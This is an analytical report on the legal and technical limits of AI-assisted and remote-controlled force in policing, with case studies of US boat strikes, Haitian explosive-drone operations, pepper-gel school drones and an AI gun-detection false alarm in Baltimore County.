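# Legal and technical limits on AI-enabled force in policing and border control

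## What is AI-enabled force, and which law governs it outside war?

AI-enabled force is physical force against people that relies partly on artificial intelligence or a remotely operated weapon. Law enforcement is the use of state power to keep order, prevent crime and guard borders, as opposed to fighting an enemy in an armed conflict. In law enforcement, AI-enabled force ranges from an arrest at gunpoint that began with a software alert to a drone that drops tear gas on a crowd. Police forces, border agencies and their private contractors are beginning to use it.

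International human rights law, national rules on police force and, in some places, AI regulation govern AI-enabled force outside armed conflict. Human rights law protects individuals from the state at all times and permits force only in response to what a person is doing. International humanitarian law, or the law of war, applies only in armed conflict, where it sets the rules for conduct and permits attacks on enemy fighters because of who they are.

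Most legal writing on armed machines has been about the battlefield. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on means of warfare, and scholars have largely followed them. In *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Brehm (2017) instead asked whether the law of war was the right starting point. She concluded that it would never be the only relevant law, and often not the main one.

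### From an alert to an autonomous weapon

The systems in use can be ranked in four levels by how much a machine does between detecting a person and hurting them.

At the lowest level, software raises an alert and an armed officer responds. For example, a program that scans school cameras for guns reports a pistol in a student's hand, and a patrol arrives with weapons drawn. The software shapes what the officers expect to find, though it applies no force itself. If the pistol is really a phone, the alert is a false positive, meaning it reports a threat or a match that is not there. Whether anyone catches the mistake depends partly on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some police forces now run "drone as first responder" programmes, which send a drone from a fixed station to an emergency call before officers arrive. The drone's footage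 may correct a false alert or produce a new one.

At the next level of involvement, AI helps with aiming or tracking. For example, an officer selects a man on a screen and the software keeps the sight on him as he moves through a crowd, while the officer decides whether to fire. Using force with the help of either alerts or tracking is AI-assisted force, which means force used by a person who relied on an AI system to detect, identify, track or aim at someone.

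The third step is the remote-controlled weapon, a weapon on a robot, drone or mount that a person aims and fires from a distance. One example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American military drone that carries missiles. A remote-controlled weapon may contain no AI, but it belongs on the ladder because it is already connected to a camera and a data link, and much of what it still needs to become autonomous is software.

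The autonomous weapon system is at the top. Once activated, it selects a target and applies force based on sensor data, without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) uses much the same definition. For example, a gun on a border fence could fire rubber bullets at any human-shaped heat source that crosses a line. The heat shape is its target profile, the sensor pattern that a system treats as a target. A guard decides to switch the gun on, perhaps hours earlier, but nobody decides whether to shoot the particular person it hits. Critics say such a weapon lacks meaningful human control, which requires a person who understands the system and the situation, and has the time and means to decide on each use of force.

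Almost all present cases in policing and border control lie on the first three steps, so a discussion limited to "killer robots" misses most of what police do with these tools. Human Rights Watch's list of long-established weapons with some autonomy includes missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which target incoming projectiles.

It also misses less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray, tear gas, electric-shock devices and rubber bullets, which are meant to stop or disperse people with a lower risk of death. These should be included because human rights law governs rubber bullets as well as rifle rounds, and a rubber bullet can blind or kill. Police are also likely to find a drone with pepper spray much easier to defend in public than one with a gun.

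### When an armed conflict exists

Whether the law of war applies depends on the facts of the violence, and a government cannot settle the question by declaration. An armed conflict between two states exists once one resorts to armed force against the other. The threshold is considerably higher for violence between a state and a non-state group.

The standard test comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried for crimes in the Bosnian war. In a 1995 decision the tribunal's appeals judges required "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. In 1997 the trial judges read this as requiring both sufficiently intense violence and sufficiently organised parties.

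Later judgments of the tribunal explained how to assess both intensity and organisation. For intensity, judges looked at how many clashes occurred and how long they lasted, what weapons were used, how many people died or fled, and whether the government had to send its army because the police could not cope. For organisation, they looked for a command structure, headquarters, a supply of arms, and the ability to plan operations and discipline members. No single factor is decisive, but both conditions must be met, so a great deal of serious violence does not count as armed conflict.

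A riot can do terrible damage in one night, but a crowd has no commander and usually disperses by morning. A burglary ring may be well organised but never fight the state. People who cross a border without permission are ordinarily neither violent nor organised as an armed force, and neither their number nor politicians' use of the word "invasion" changes that. The 1997 judgment distinguished armed conflict from "banditry, unorganized and short-lived insurrections, or terrorist activities".

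Drug cartels are harder to classify. Some have a chain of command and military weapons, and some lawyers have argued that the fighting between Mexico's forces and its largest cartels amounts to an armed conflict. A profit motive does not exclude a group, because the test concerns what the group does and how it is organized. Only violence between that group and the state that claims to be fighting it counts.

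### An armed man asleep in a house

Suppose the authorities learn that a man with a rifle is asleep in a certain house.

If he is an enemy fighter in an armed conflict, the law of war may allow an attack on him where he lies. His membership of the enemy force makes him a target even though he is no danger to anyone at that hour. But the attackers must call off the strike if they expect the harm to civilians, such as a family in the next room, to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They also may not attack him once he has surrendered or wounds have put him out of action.

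Soldiers also have to be right about a target's status, which is difficult when the enemy wears no uniform. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts someone as a member of an armed group only if their continuing function is to fight, so a person who only smuggles or raises money for the group remains a civilian. The United States defines membership more broadly.

Now suppose the same man, with the same rifle, is wanted for murder in a country at peace. While he is asleep he threatens nobody, and the police must try to arrest him. Three requirements lead to this result. Necessity means that no milder means would achieve the lawful aim at that moment, and here the police can surround the house, wait, and call on him to come out. Proportionality, in policing, means that the harm done must not exceed what the threat justifies. Precaution requires the police to plan and equip the operation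 to avoid or minimise force, so they should bring a negotiator and a shield as well as guns. If he wakes and aims at an officer, they may be entitled to shoot, because his conduct has changed.

The word "proportionality" causes confusion because it means different things in the law of war and the law of policing. In war, it means weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, without counting the death of the fighter being targeted. In policing, the suspect's life counts when judging whether force is proportionate.

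The distinction between status and conduct matters a great deal for machines. An engineer can at least try to program a sensor to recognize a status category, such as a tank, a warship or a uniform, but conduct has to be judged for one person at one moment. Brehm concludes that autonomous weapons have some lawful scope where the law of war permits "categorical" targeting, but extremely little under human rights law, where the state must justify force against each individual. Outside the conduct of hostilities, she writes, a human being must be personally engaged in every instance of force. Her conclusion is a scholar's reading of general principles and of cases mostly from the European Court of Human Rights, which has had few occasions to consider automated killing. But it follows closely from the rule that protects the sleeping suspect.

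### Occupied territory

Human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict, and under military occupation the same soldiers are bound by both human rights law and the law of war. An occupying army controls the territory and has a duty to maintain public order there, so a good part of its work is police work. The International Court of Justice, in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, found that Israel's human rights obligations applied there alongside the law of war, a finding Israel disputed.

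A remote-controlled turret above a checkpoint in such a place might face teenagers with stones at noon, when the rules for policing govern any tear gas it fires. If organised fighters attack the post that evening, the operator may treat them as enemy fighters. The turret, its camera and perhaps its tracking software are the same in both cases, so somebody has to notice when the situation changes and when it changes back. Brehm would permit the use of any autonomous weapon only if people keep enough control to work out, in time, which rules govern the force and to adapt the operation to them.

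### When a government calls crime a war

The opposite problem arises when a government applies the rules of war to what looks like policing. Since 2 September 2025, the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. By 1 December 2026, it had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). A strike on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

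The government claims that this is an armed conflict. In an autumn 2025 notice, President Trump's administration told Congress that he had determined the cartels to be "non-state armed groups" whose actions amounted to an armed attack on the United States, and that the country was in a "non-international armed conflict" with them, according to KSL's *Trump determines US is at war with drug cartels*. The notice described the cartels as "more armed, well organized, and violent", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. That wording fits the two conditions from the Tadić case fairly closely. Under this claim, an analysis on the legal site Just Security explained, the military may kill cartel members on the basis of their status, as it may kill the fighter asleep in the house.

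The fuller argument is in a memo of 5 September 2025 by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions generally bind the executive branch. The memo is still secret, but *Killing Spree*, a report by Isacson and Walsh for the Washington Office on Latin America, a human rights group, pieces together its reasoning from press accounts. The lawyers reportedly held that the cartels sell drugs to finance a violent struggle, and that the cocaine is the real target, so any deaths count as enemy casualties or collateral damage. The administration thus relies on a conflict to argue that the killings are not murder, even though the lawyers reportedly also held that the strikes are not "hostilities" of the kind that needs approval from Congress.

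Critics reply that no armed conflict exists. Isacson and Walsh point out that the traffickers have not fought the United States in any sustained way, and that doing so would ruin their business. Selling a drug that kills its users is a grave crime, but it is not an exchange of armed violence. It is also unclear who the enemy is. PBS's *Trump declares U.S. in non-international armed conflict with drug cartels* reported that Pentagon officials who briefed Congress could not supply a list of the groups.

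Outside armed conflict, the policing rules apply, and the US boat strikes fall far short of them. According to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, the state must first try measures such as arrest and may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that nobody on the boats appeared to pose such a threat. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, calls the strikes extrajudicial killing of civilians and wants Congress to end them through the annual defence bill (*Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, 2026). Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara (2026), in *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful*, object that the government has expanded military force into a law enforcement mission.

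The US Coast Guard has long used a milder means of stopping such boats. It hails them, then fires warning shots, then shoots out the engines. Two former officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say this has stopped more than 1,000 vessels "without deliberate loss of life". The Coast Guard has also been acquiring long-range drones of the same MQ-9 family that the military uses against the boats, but without missiles, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered that interdiction does not work because smugglers treat the loss of two per cent of their cargo as a business cost. That argument about deterrence might persuade in a war, but in policing a state may not kill one suspect to discourage others.

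The strikes would be hard to justify even under the law of war. Status-based force requires knowing a person's status, but the order of 5 August 2025 that authorised the strikes reportedly did not require the military to positively identify any individual, according to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge hearing a suit for the memo's release. In the first attack, a commander ordered the strike that killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage, although the law of war forbids attacks on the shipwrecked.

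On the public facts, the critics are right about the threshold, but some caution is warranted because the government's best case may be in the memo. On 30 September 2026, Engelmayer found that officials had treated the memo as their working law, which removed two of the legal grounds for withholding it. On 27 October, he refused to drop his demand for details of who had seen it. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) noted after the September ruling that the administration had yet to explain its rationale to the American public.

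The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main human rights treaty, does not bind it outside its own territory. The UN committee that interprets the treaty disagrees. American murder law, however, expressly extends to the high seas.

No public evidence shows that AI selected or tracked any of the boats for a strike, but there is a reasonable basis for suspecting that it did. US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, has for years had access to Maven, a Palantir system that finds objects in drone and satellite imagery. A former adviser to the command has said that it once used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel, which a crew then boarded. *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, by the newsletter writer theiceman, collects this record. When theiceman asked the command about the strikes, a spokesperson declined to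 answer, citing operational security.

General Francis Donovan, its commander, told senators in March 2026 that "only humans" had been involved in the previous night's targeting, adding that "the data was helping us make decisions". His answer covered one night and does not rule out software finding a boat before the humans start to deliberate. A lawyer whom theiceman interviewed infers from the speed and number of the strikes that Maven must be involved, but an unnamed source told theiceman that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used the system. The boarding remains the clearest recorded example of the command using Maven against smugglers. It belongs on the lowest step of the ladder, where an AI alert is followed by armed people in a boat.

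## Which armed robots and drones have police and their contractors used?

In nearly every known case of an armed robot or drone in policing, a remote operator watched a screen and decided when to use the weapon. These machines therefore belong on the third step of the ladder, with the remote-controlled weapons. The cases differ much more in whether the machines have been used on people and how much harm they did. Police in Dallas have killed a man with a robot, police in India have dropped tear gas on protesters, and a task force in Haiti has killed more than a thousand people with explosive drones. American schools are so far only testing drones that carry pepper gel. For some other machines, the main evidence is a trade show or the maker's sales figures.

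### A bomb on a robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and injured nine others, then held out inside a college building. After hours of negotiation, officers fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to a wall near him and set off the charge. The blast killed him, making Dallas police the first to kill a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

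The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan, and his officers carried it out. Software did not choose the target or the timing. The police knew whom they were attacking and what he had done, and they believed that he would kill again. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers. It is still fair to ask whether the robot could have carried something less lethal than a bomb.

Dallas police had bought the robot for bomb disposal, and officers turned it into a weapon in one evening. A list of the weapons a police department has bought may therefore not show what weapons the department could improvise in an emergency.

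Police have nonetheless rarely used robots to kill. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police departments often turn down what the industry offers. For example, companies made special explosive charges for ending sieges and rushed to put facial recognition in body cameras, but departments did not want them. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police robots carry explosives in extreme cases, but reversed the decision after a public outcry.

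### Tear gas and pepper from the air

On 13 February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana began dropping tear-gas canisters from drones on protesting farmers at Shambhu, on the border with Punjab. Thousands of farmers had set out for Delhi that month to demand guaranteed crop prices, and the police stopped them at Shambhu. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors. Officials in Punjab objected that Haryana's drones had crossed into their state.

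Police operators flew these drones and decided when to release the gas, but they had less control over whom it hurt. Unlike a marksman's shot, which is aimed at one person, a canister that falls into a crowd affects everyone near it, including people trying to leave. A drone can also drop gas at the back of a crowd, far from any confrontation at the police line and farther than officers on foot could throw a canister.

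Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians at the Gaza fence in 2018, before drones were used this way in India. Manufacturers had already been offering similar machines. Har and Lauer's article includes a photograph of a paintball-shooting robot that Israeli riot police displayed at a defence exhibition in 2010. In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf unveiled the Skunk, a drone that fires pepper balls from four barrels, and told the BBC that a mining company had ordered 25 of them. In 2016 Chinese developers presented AnBot, a patrol robot with an electric-shock device that a remote operator could trigger, and it later patrolled Shenzhen airport. The order and the patrols show that customers were interested, but not that anyone used the weapons on a person.

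### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti is by far the deadliest case. Since 1 March 2025, a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has used small drones carrying explosives to attack the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The task force consists of Haitian police officers and nearly 200 foreign contractors from Vectus Global, the company of Erik Prince, who previously ran the security firm Blackwater. The US State Department has licensed Vectus for this work, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*.

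The drones are "first-person view" models, similar to those that both sides use in the war in Ukraine. The pilot wears closed goggles and sees through the drone's camera until the drone explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). Accounts of the strikes mention pilots but not targeting software. The task force has also fired on people from helicopters.

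It is much less clear who chooses the targets. JURIST reported that the international community had received no information on the task force's mandate or composition. The force also operates outside the normal oversight of the National Police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. In Amnesty International's *Haiti*, Ana Piquer, the organisation's Americas director, called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

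#### How many people the drones have killed

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch published the fullest count of drone deaths, which Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes at length. Between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, 141 drone operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. According to IntelliNews, the number of attacks researchers recorded rose from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January. One strike killed 57 people.

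That is nearly nine deaths per operation. Il Post calculated from similar figures that each drone had killed about eight people, whereas a drone of this type usually kills one person in Ukraine. It suggested that Haiti's crowded neighbourhoods might explain the difference. But some operations used more than one drone, so the average per drone must be lower.

Human Rights Watch's count stops in January 2026. The United Nations has published later figures, but they mostly cover security operations as a whole, including gunfire on the ground. According to the latest figures, reported in Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026), operations against gangs killed at least 514 people and injured 235 between July and September 2026. The private military company supported some of these operations.

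For the drones in particular, the UN's quarterly reports give the number of victims who had no connection to the gangs:

- In the last quarter of 2025, aerial strikes killed or injured at least 32 such people, according to the United Nations' *Quarterly Report on the human rights situation in Haiti* (2026). This figure includes the victims of a helicopter.
- In the first quarter of 2026 the number was 69, five of them children. Small Wars Journal attributes all 69 to a single attack on a gang leader's home, but the UN statement it quotes gives the figure as a total for the quarter.
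- In the second quarter it fell to nine, six of them children, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), a statement by the UN's office in the country.
- In the third quarter explosive drones killed at least four people, two of them children, and injured ten, according to Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which appears to count only people outside the gangs.

Il Post attributes the recent slowdown in strikes to gangs leaving some of the central districts that the task force used to hit most often. The slowdown does not necessarily mean that the pilots have become more careful.

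All the civilian figures are probably too low. Relatives of the dead and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Both groups have an interest in saying so, but the official categories are also unreliable, because somebody has to decide whether a young man who died in a gang's territory was a fighter, a lookout or a neighbour. Gangs force children to work as couriers and lookouts, as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, pointed out in remarks reported by the Miami Herald.

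The death toll of the best-known strike is also uncertain. On 20 September 2025, security forces sent two explosive drones to a birthday party for a gang leader, Steevenson Albert, in the Simon Pelé district, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. Children were at the party and in the street nearby. The UN human rights office describes four children killed while playing in the street. Small Wars Journal reports 13 dead, three of them children, and also quotes a research group's figure of 15 civilians, eight of them children. A live camera view did not prevent these deaths. The pilot could presumably see that it was a party, so the failure lay either in the decision to attack a party or in what the pilot could make out in the last seconds.

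#### What the strikes have achieved

Haiti's government turned to drones because its police were losing. Henry Ziemer of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls them "a stopgap measure" in Inter-American Dialogue's *What’s Behind the Use of Drones in Haiti’s Conflict?* A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. He nodded with resignation when asked whether the drones also did some good, but doubted that the police had enough people to hold the districts they had recently retaken.

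The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reached a similarly mixed conclusion in a March 2026 study quoted in Small Wars Journal. The strikes had forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks harder, but had not killed any major leader or led to an arrest. The gangs had responded by digging shelters and surrounding themselves with civilians, which makes later strikes more dangerous to bystanders.

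The weapons have also killed people who handle them. Two Haitian police officers died in August 2025 when an explosive drone accidentally exploded at their base, according to The Express Tribune's *1200 people dead as Haitian security forces ramp up targeting of gangs* (2026). El Salvador sent troops with their own explosive drones in late October 2026, and three of its soldiers have since died in the same way, Il Post reported. The Gang Suppression Force, which the UN Security Council authorised, uses drones only for reconnaissance. Canada supplied Haiti with drones, but only after the Haitian government promised not to kill people with them, according to The San Juan Daily Star.

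#### Which law applies in Haiti

The task force may be entitled to attack gang members as enemy fighters if Haiti is in an armed conflict, but otherwise most of the strikes are probably unlawful killings.

UN human rights officials judge the strikes by the rules for policing. Türk said in October 2025 that most of the strikes were likely unlawful under human rights law. According to UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*, his office's spokesperson, Marta Hurtado, said in early 2026 that some or even most of the drone and helicopter attacks could be described as targeted killings, because the attackers appeared to have identified particular people in advance and set out to kill them. The office found no sign that Haitian judicial authorities had opened an investigation. Human Rights Watch also treated the strikes as law enforcement and called some of them apparent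 extrajudicial killings.

War Watch, a project of the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, takes the opposing view. It concluded that Haiti is in an armed conflict with Viv Ansanm, a coalition that the country's two main gang alliances formed in 2023. Five scholars involved in the project use the two conditions from the Tadić case to defend this conclusion in the Lieber Institute's *Haiti's Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026).

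Few people dispute the intensity of the violence, which killed more than 5,600 people in 2024. They disagree mostly about how organised the gangs are. The scholars describe a coalition led by Jimmy Chérizier, whose commanders enforce discipline. It has between 12,000 and 20,000 members and controls an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince. In an attack that took planning, its gangs struck state institutions together on 29 February 2024, while the then prime minister was in Nairobi to sign an agreement for a foreign police mission.

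They also argue that whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact, so institutions that refer only to human rights law cannot settle it through their wording. The Security Council's 2025 resolution on the Gang Suppression Force does not mention the law of war, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses wording that suggests it sees no armed conflict.

On these facts, the case that an armed conflict exists is much stronger in Haiti than in the Caribbean, where the traffickers have hardly fought back. The weak point in the Haitian case is the unity of the Viv Ansanm coalition. BINUH recorded 463 deaths in fighting between rival gangs in and around the capital from April to June 2026. If those gangs belong to Viv Ansanm, its leaders have less control than the scholars suggest.

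Even if War Watch is right, its conclusion does not cover every strike. It could not establish a separate armed conflict with Gran Grif, the gang that controls much of northern Artibonite, a region north of the capital. The contractors have also supported air operations in Artibonite, according to a United Nations report to the Security Council (2026). An attack on Gran Grif there would probably fall under the policing rules, based on War Watch's findings. Even the law of war would not excuse every attack on the Viv Ansanm coalition, because it limits harm to civilians. The scholars add that up to half of the coalition's members may be children, and that under their view a child who takes a direct part in the fighting can become a lawful target.

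### Pepper-gel drones in American schools

The war in Ukraine also inspired a much milder weapon, drones stationed in schools to stop gunmen. Justin Marston, an entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, had the idea after learning how Ukrainian forces used small drones. His company's system, Campus Guardian Angel, is now being tested in American schools. News reports also call the company Mithril Defense.

The first school to take part was Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones, according to Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*. Each is about the size of a pizza and sits in a ballistic box in a hallway. In an emergency the system should work as follows:

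1. A member of staff presses an alert button, which notifies the company's control room in Austin.
2. A company commander there loads a digital map of the school, issues a flight plan and coordinates with the school and the police.
3. Pilots in Austin fly the drones through the building, using the on-board cameras to look for the attacker, while the police receive the live video.
4. The drones try to distract or disable the attacker with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, or by ramming into the person at up to 50 miles per hour.

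The company commander also "makes decisions on engagement", according to Facilities Dive, a trade publication. So a private employee about a thousand miles away may decide to use force on someone in a Florida school. The pilots include former drone racers as well as military and police veterans.

The company aims for its drones to reach an attacker within 15 seconds of taking off. Facilities Dive reported that they could use pepper or take other action "within a minute". A drone at 50 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres in 15 seconds, so distance should not be the main problem. But somebody has to raise the alarm first, and the pilots need a clear route and a good idea of where to go.

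#### Who pays, and where the trials stand

Florida's legislature set aside $557,000 for the trial in its 2025–26 budget. Georgia followed with $550,000 for five high schools, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*. One school dropped out and the state picked a replacement. The others were still deciding whether to take part when WABE updated its report. The Georgia trial runs until June 2027 unless lawmakers extend it.

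CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* added Colorado to the list in July 2026, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026) reported a total of at least nine schools. Marston had said earlier that installations were under way in four Texas school districts and a university, but neither July report lists Texas among the states installing the drones, and Blad mentions only demonstrations there. The Texas installations are therefore more safely treated as a company statement.

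A box of six drones costs $15,000, and the company estimates that most schools need three to 15 boxes. Schools can also lease the equipment with the pilots' services included for about 50 cents per square foot a year.

#### Does AI detect the gun?

Reports conflict on whether AI plays any part. The more detailed accounts, from Blad, Facilities Dive and WABE, describe staff who raise the alarm and people who fly the drones, and the company advertises the drones as "human-piloted". The OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the drones as AI-powered and mentions AI gun detection, but an AI wrote that summary and the more detailed accounts do not support it.

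The better evidence suggests that the Deltona system is a remote-controlled weapon, used after a person raises the alarm. Gun-detection software would be easy to add, because many schools already have cameras that could run it. If the software mistook a student's phone for a gun, it could launch the drones at him, and the pilots would have a few seconds to notice the mistake.

#### The case for the drones and the case against

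The company argues that a drone already in the hallway could delay an attacker until the police arrive. Marston says that most deaths in a school shooting occur in the first 120 seconds, while the police typically need minutes to get there. He compares the system to fire sprinklers, which work alongside extinguishers and fire drills, and he accepts that schools would still need officers, training and violence prevention. The local sheriff, Mike Chitwood, supports the trial. The drones could also reasonably be defended as a precaution, since a pilot in Austin is in no danger and has less reason than a frightened officer to shoot at the wrong person.

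Critics doubt the plan would work in a real attack. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that its assumptions do not match how shootings happen. Gunmen have moved very quickly in past attacks, and several teachers often press their alert buttons at once, so the pilots may not know where to send the drones.

The drones also cannot get through a closed door unless someone opens it. They can break windows, but not those with a ballistic coating. Schools have spent years learning to close and lock their doors during an attack, and some have coated their windows to keep gunmen out, so following the usual safety advice limits where the drones can go.

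The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries more about what happens once a drone arrives. The drone might provoke the gunman, or he might shoot at it and hit students fleeing behind it. The pilots could also hurt a bystander or someone trying to help. EFF notes that online demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins in tidy surroundings. More broadly, it fears that drones in schools will get people used to armed drones elsewhere. The police technology company Axon paused work on a Taser drone for schools after a public backlash in 2022.

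Neither side has any field evidence, because nobody has used the drones in a school shooting. The trials are unlikely to provide it. *Education Week* had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by late May 2026, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools. Even if the nine schools face several times the average risk, the chance that one of them has a shooting during the school year is well below one in fifty. Georgia's legislators will therefore have to decide on further funding without knowing whether the drones work. They would learn much more from unannounced exercises, with locked doors and volunteers who run and hide, than from waiting another year.

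### Unarmed police drones that could carry weapons

Far more police drones carry only cameras than carry weapons. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American police, fire and other emergency agencies had the federal waivers they need for drone-as-first-responder programmes, according to EFF. Some of these agencies have not yet started a programme. The Federal Aviation Administration simplified the waiver process in April 2025, and over the next ten months it issued more waivers than in the previous seven years.

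The waivers let agencies fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Software increasingly flies them from the launch station to the scene, so one person can supervise several drones. Police departments say the video helps officers understand a situation before they arrive, but many flights respond to minor matters. An analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, which EFF cites, found that drones often went to calls about loud music, homeless people or mental health.

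These drones apply no force, but they already have much of what a remote-controlled weapon needs: launch stations across a city, a video link and trained operators. Police could add a pepper-gel dispenser without building a new network. Flock Safety similarly expanded the use of its police drones in 2025, turning them into flying licence-plate readers with very little additional software. Officers in Dallas had already armed a machine they bought for another purpose, and had done so quickly.

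Armed fleets are not inevitable. Police departments have turned down other weapons, as White pointed out, and the added weight of a weapon shortens a drone's flight time. But EFF argues that company policy now does more than legislation to keep weapons off American police drones, and Skydio, one of the largest suppliers, has recently softened its position on arming drones for the military. If police did arm these automated fleets, an operator supervising four cameras could easily miss something on one of them, and the wrong person could be hurt as a result.

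### Where the cases stand on the ladder

None of the cases below is confirmed to have involved fully autonomous force. Secrecy around the operations in Haiti makes it unclear who chooses the targets there, but the evidence points to human pilots.

| Case | Stage | Weapon | Who decides to use force | Known role of software | Result | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk drone, South Africa, 2014 | Marketing and reported sale | Pepper balls | Remote operator | Unclear | Company reported 25 orders | 3 |
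| Dallas, July 2016 | Use | Explosive on a bomb-disposal robot | Police chief and his officers | None in targeting | Gunman killed | 3 |
| AnBot, China, 2016 | Display and patrols | Electric-shock device | Remote operator | Helps the robot patrol | Use of the weapon unconfirmed | 3 |
| Haryana, India, February 2024 | Use | Tear-gas canisters | Police operators | None reported in targeting | Protesters gassed | 3 |
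| Haiti, since March 2025 | Use | Explosive drones | Pilots steer; who picks targets is undisclosed | None reported in targeting | At least 1,243 killed by January 2026 | 3 |
| US school drones, 2026–27 | Trial | Pepper gel and ramming | Company commander in Texas | AI gun detection reported but doubtful | Never used in a real shooting | 3 |
| US drone-as-first-responder programmes | Use, unarmed | None | Officers on the ground | Automates much of the flight | Over 1,000 agencies with waivers | At most 1, when AI alerts guide armed officers |

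## What happens when an AI alert sends officers to confront someone?

Even on the lowest step of the ladder, an AI alert can lead police to point guns at someone who has done nothing wrong. Software makes an error, people pass it on, and officers arrive expecting a gun or a stolen car. In the worst cases below, either nobody checked the alert properly, or somebody did but the officers never heard the result.

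An alert usually goes through six stages:

1. A sensor records something, such as a boy's hand on a school camera.
2. Software classifies the image, giving it a score for how closely it resembles a gun, a wanted face or a stolen car's number plate.
3. If the score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert.
4. A person reviews the alert and confirms or cancels it.
5. Someone sends officers, usually with a short description by phone or radio.
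6. The officers meet the person and decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to use force.

The uncertainty in an alert tends to get lost before it reaches officers. The software's score allows for error, but officers may hear only that somebody has a gun. This also happens without AI. In November 2014, a caller in Cleveland, Ohio, told the emergency line that someone in a park was pointing a gun that was "probably fake". The officers never heard this, and one of them shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving.

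### A bag of Doritos in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while they waited for a ride home after football practice. The school's cameras sent video to Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches for visible firearms. The program flagged what Allen was holding as a possible firearm.

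The official timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued the alert.
- By 7:06 the school district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a liaison from the county police had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so that officer called the local precinct.
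- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

Omnilert's monitoring staff had also looked at the image before forwarding it, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district's reviewers assessed it correctly in about two minutes, which was 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The principal initially missed the alert's cancellation, according to findings by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported by The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in this way on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

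Under the district's procedure, the principal received alerts only for awareness, and the safety office decided whether to call the police. But the principal could also reach the police through the school resource officer, and no one relayed the cancellation through that channel. Sending the alert to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, did not prevent armed officers from coming.

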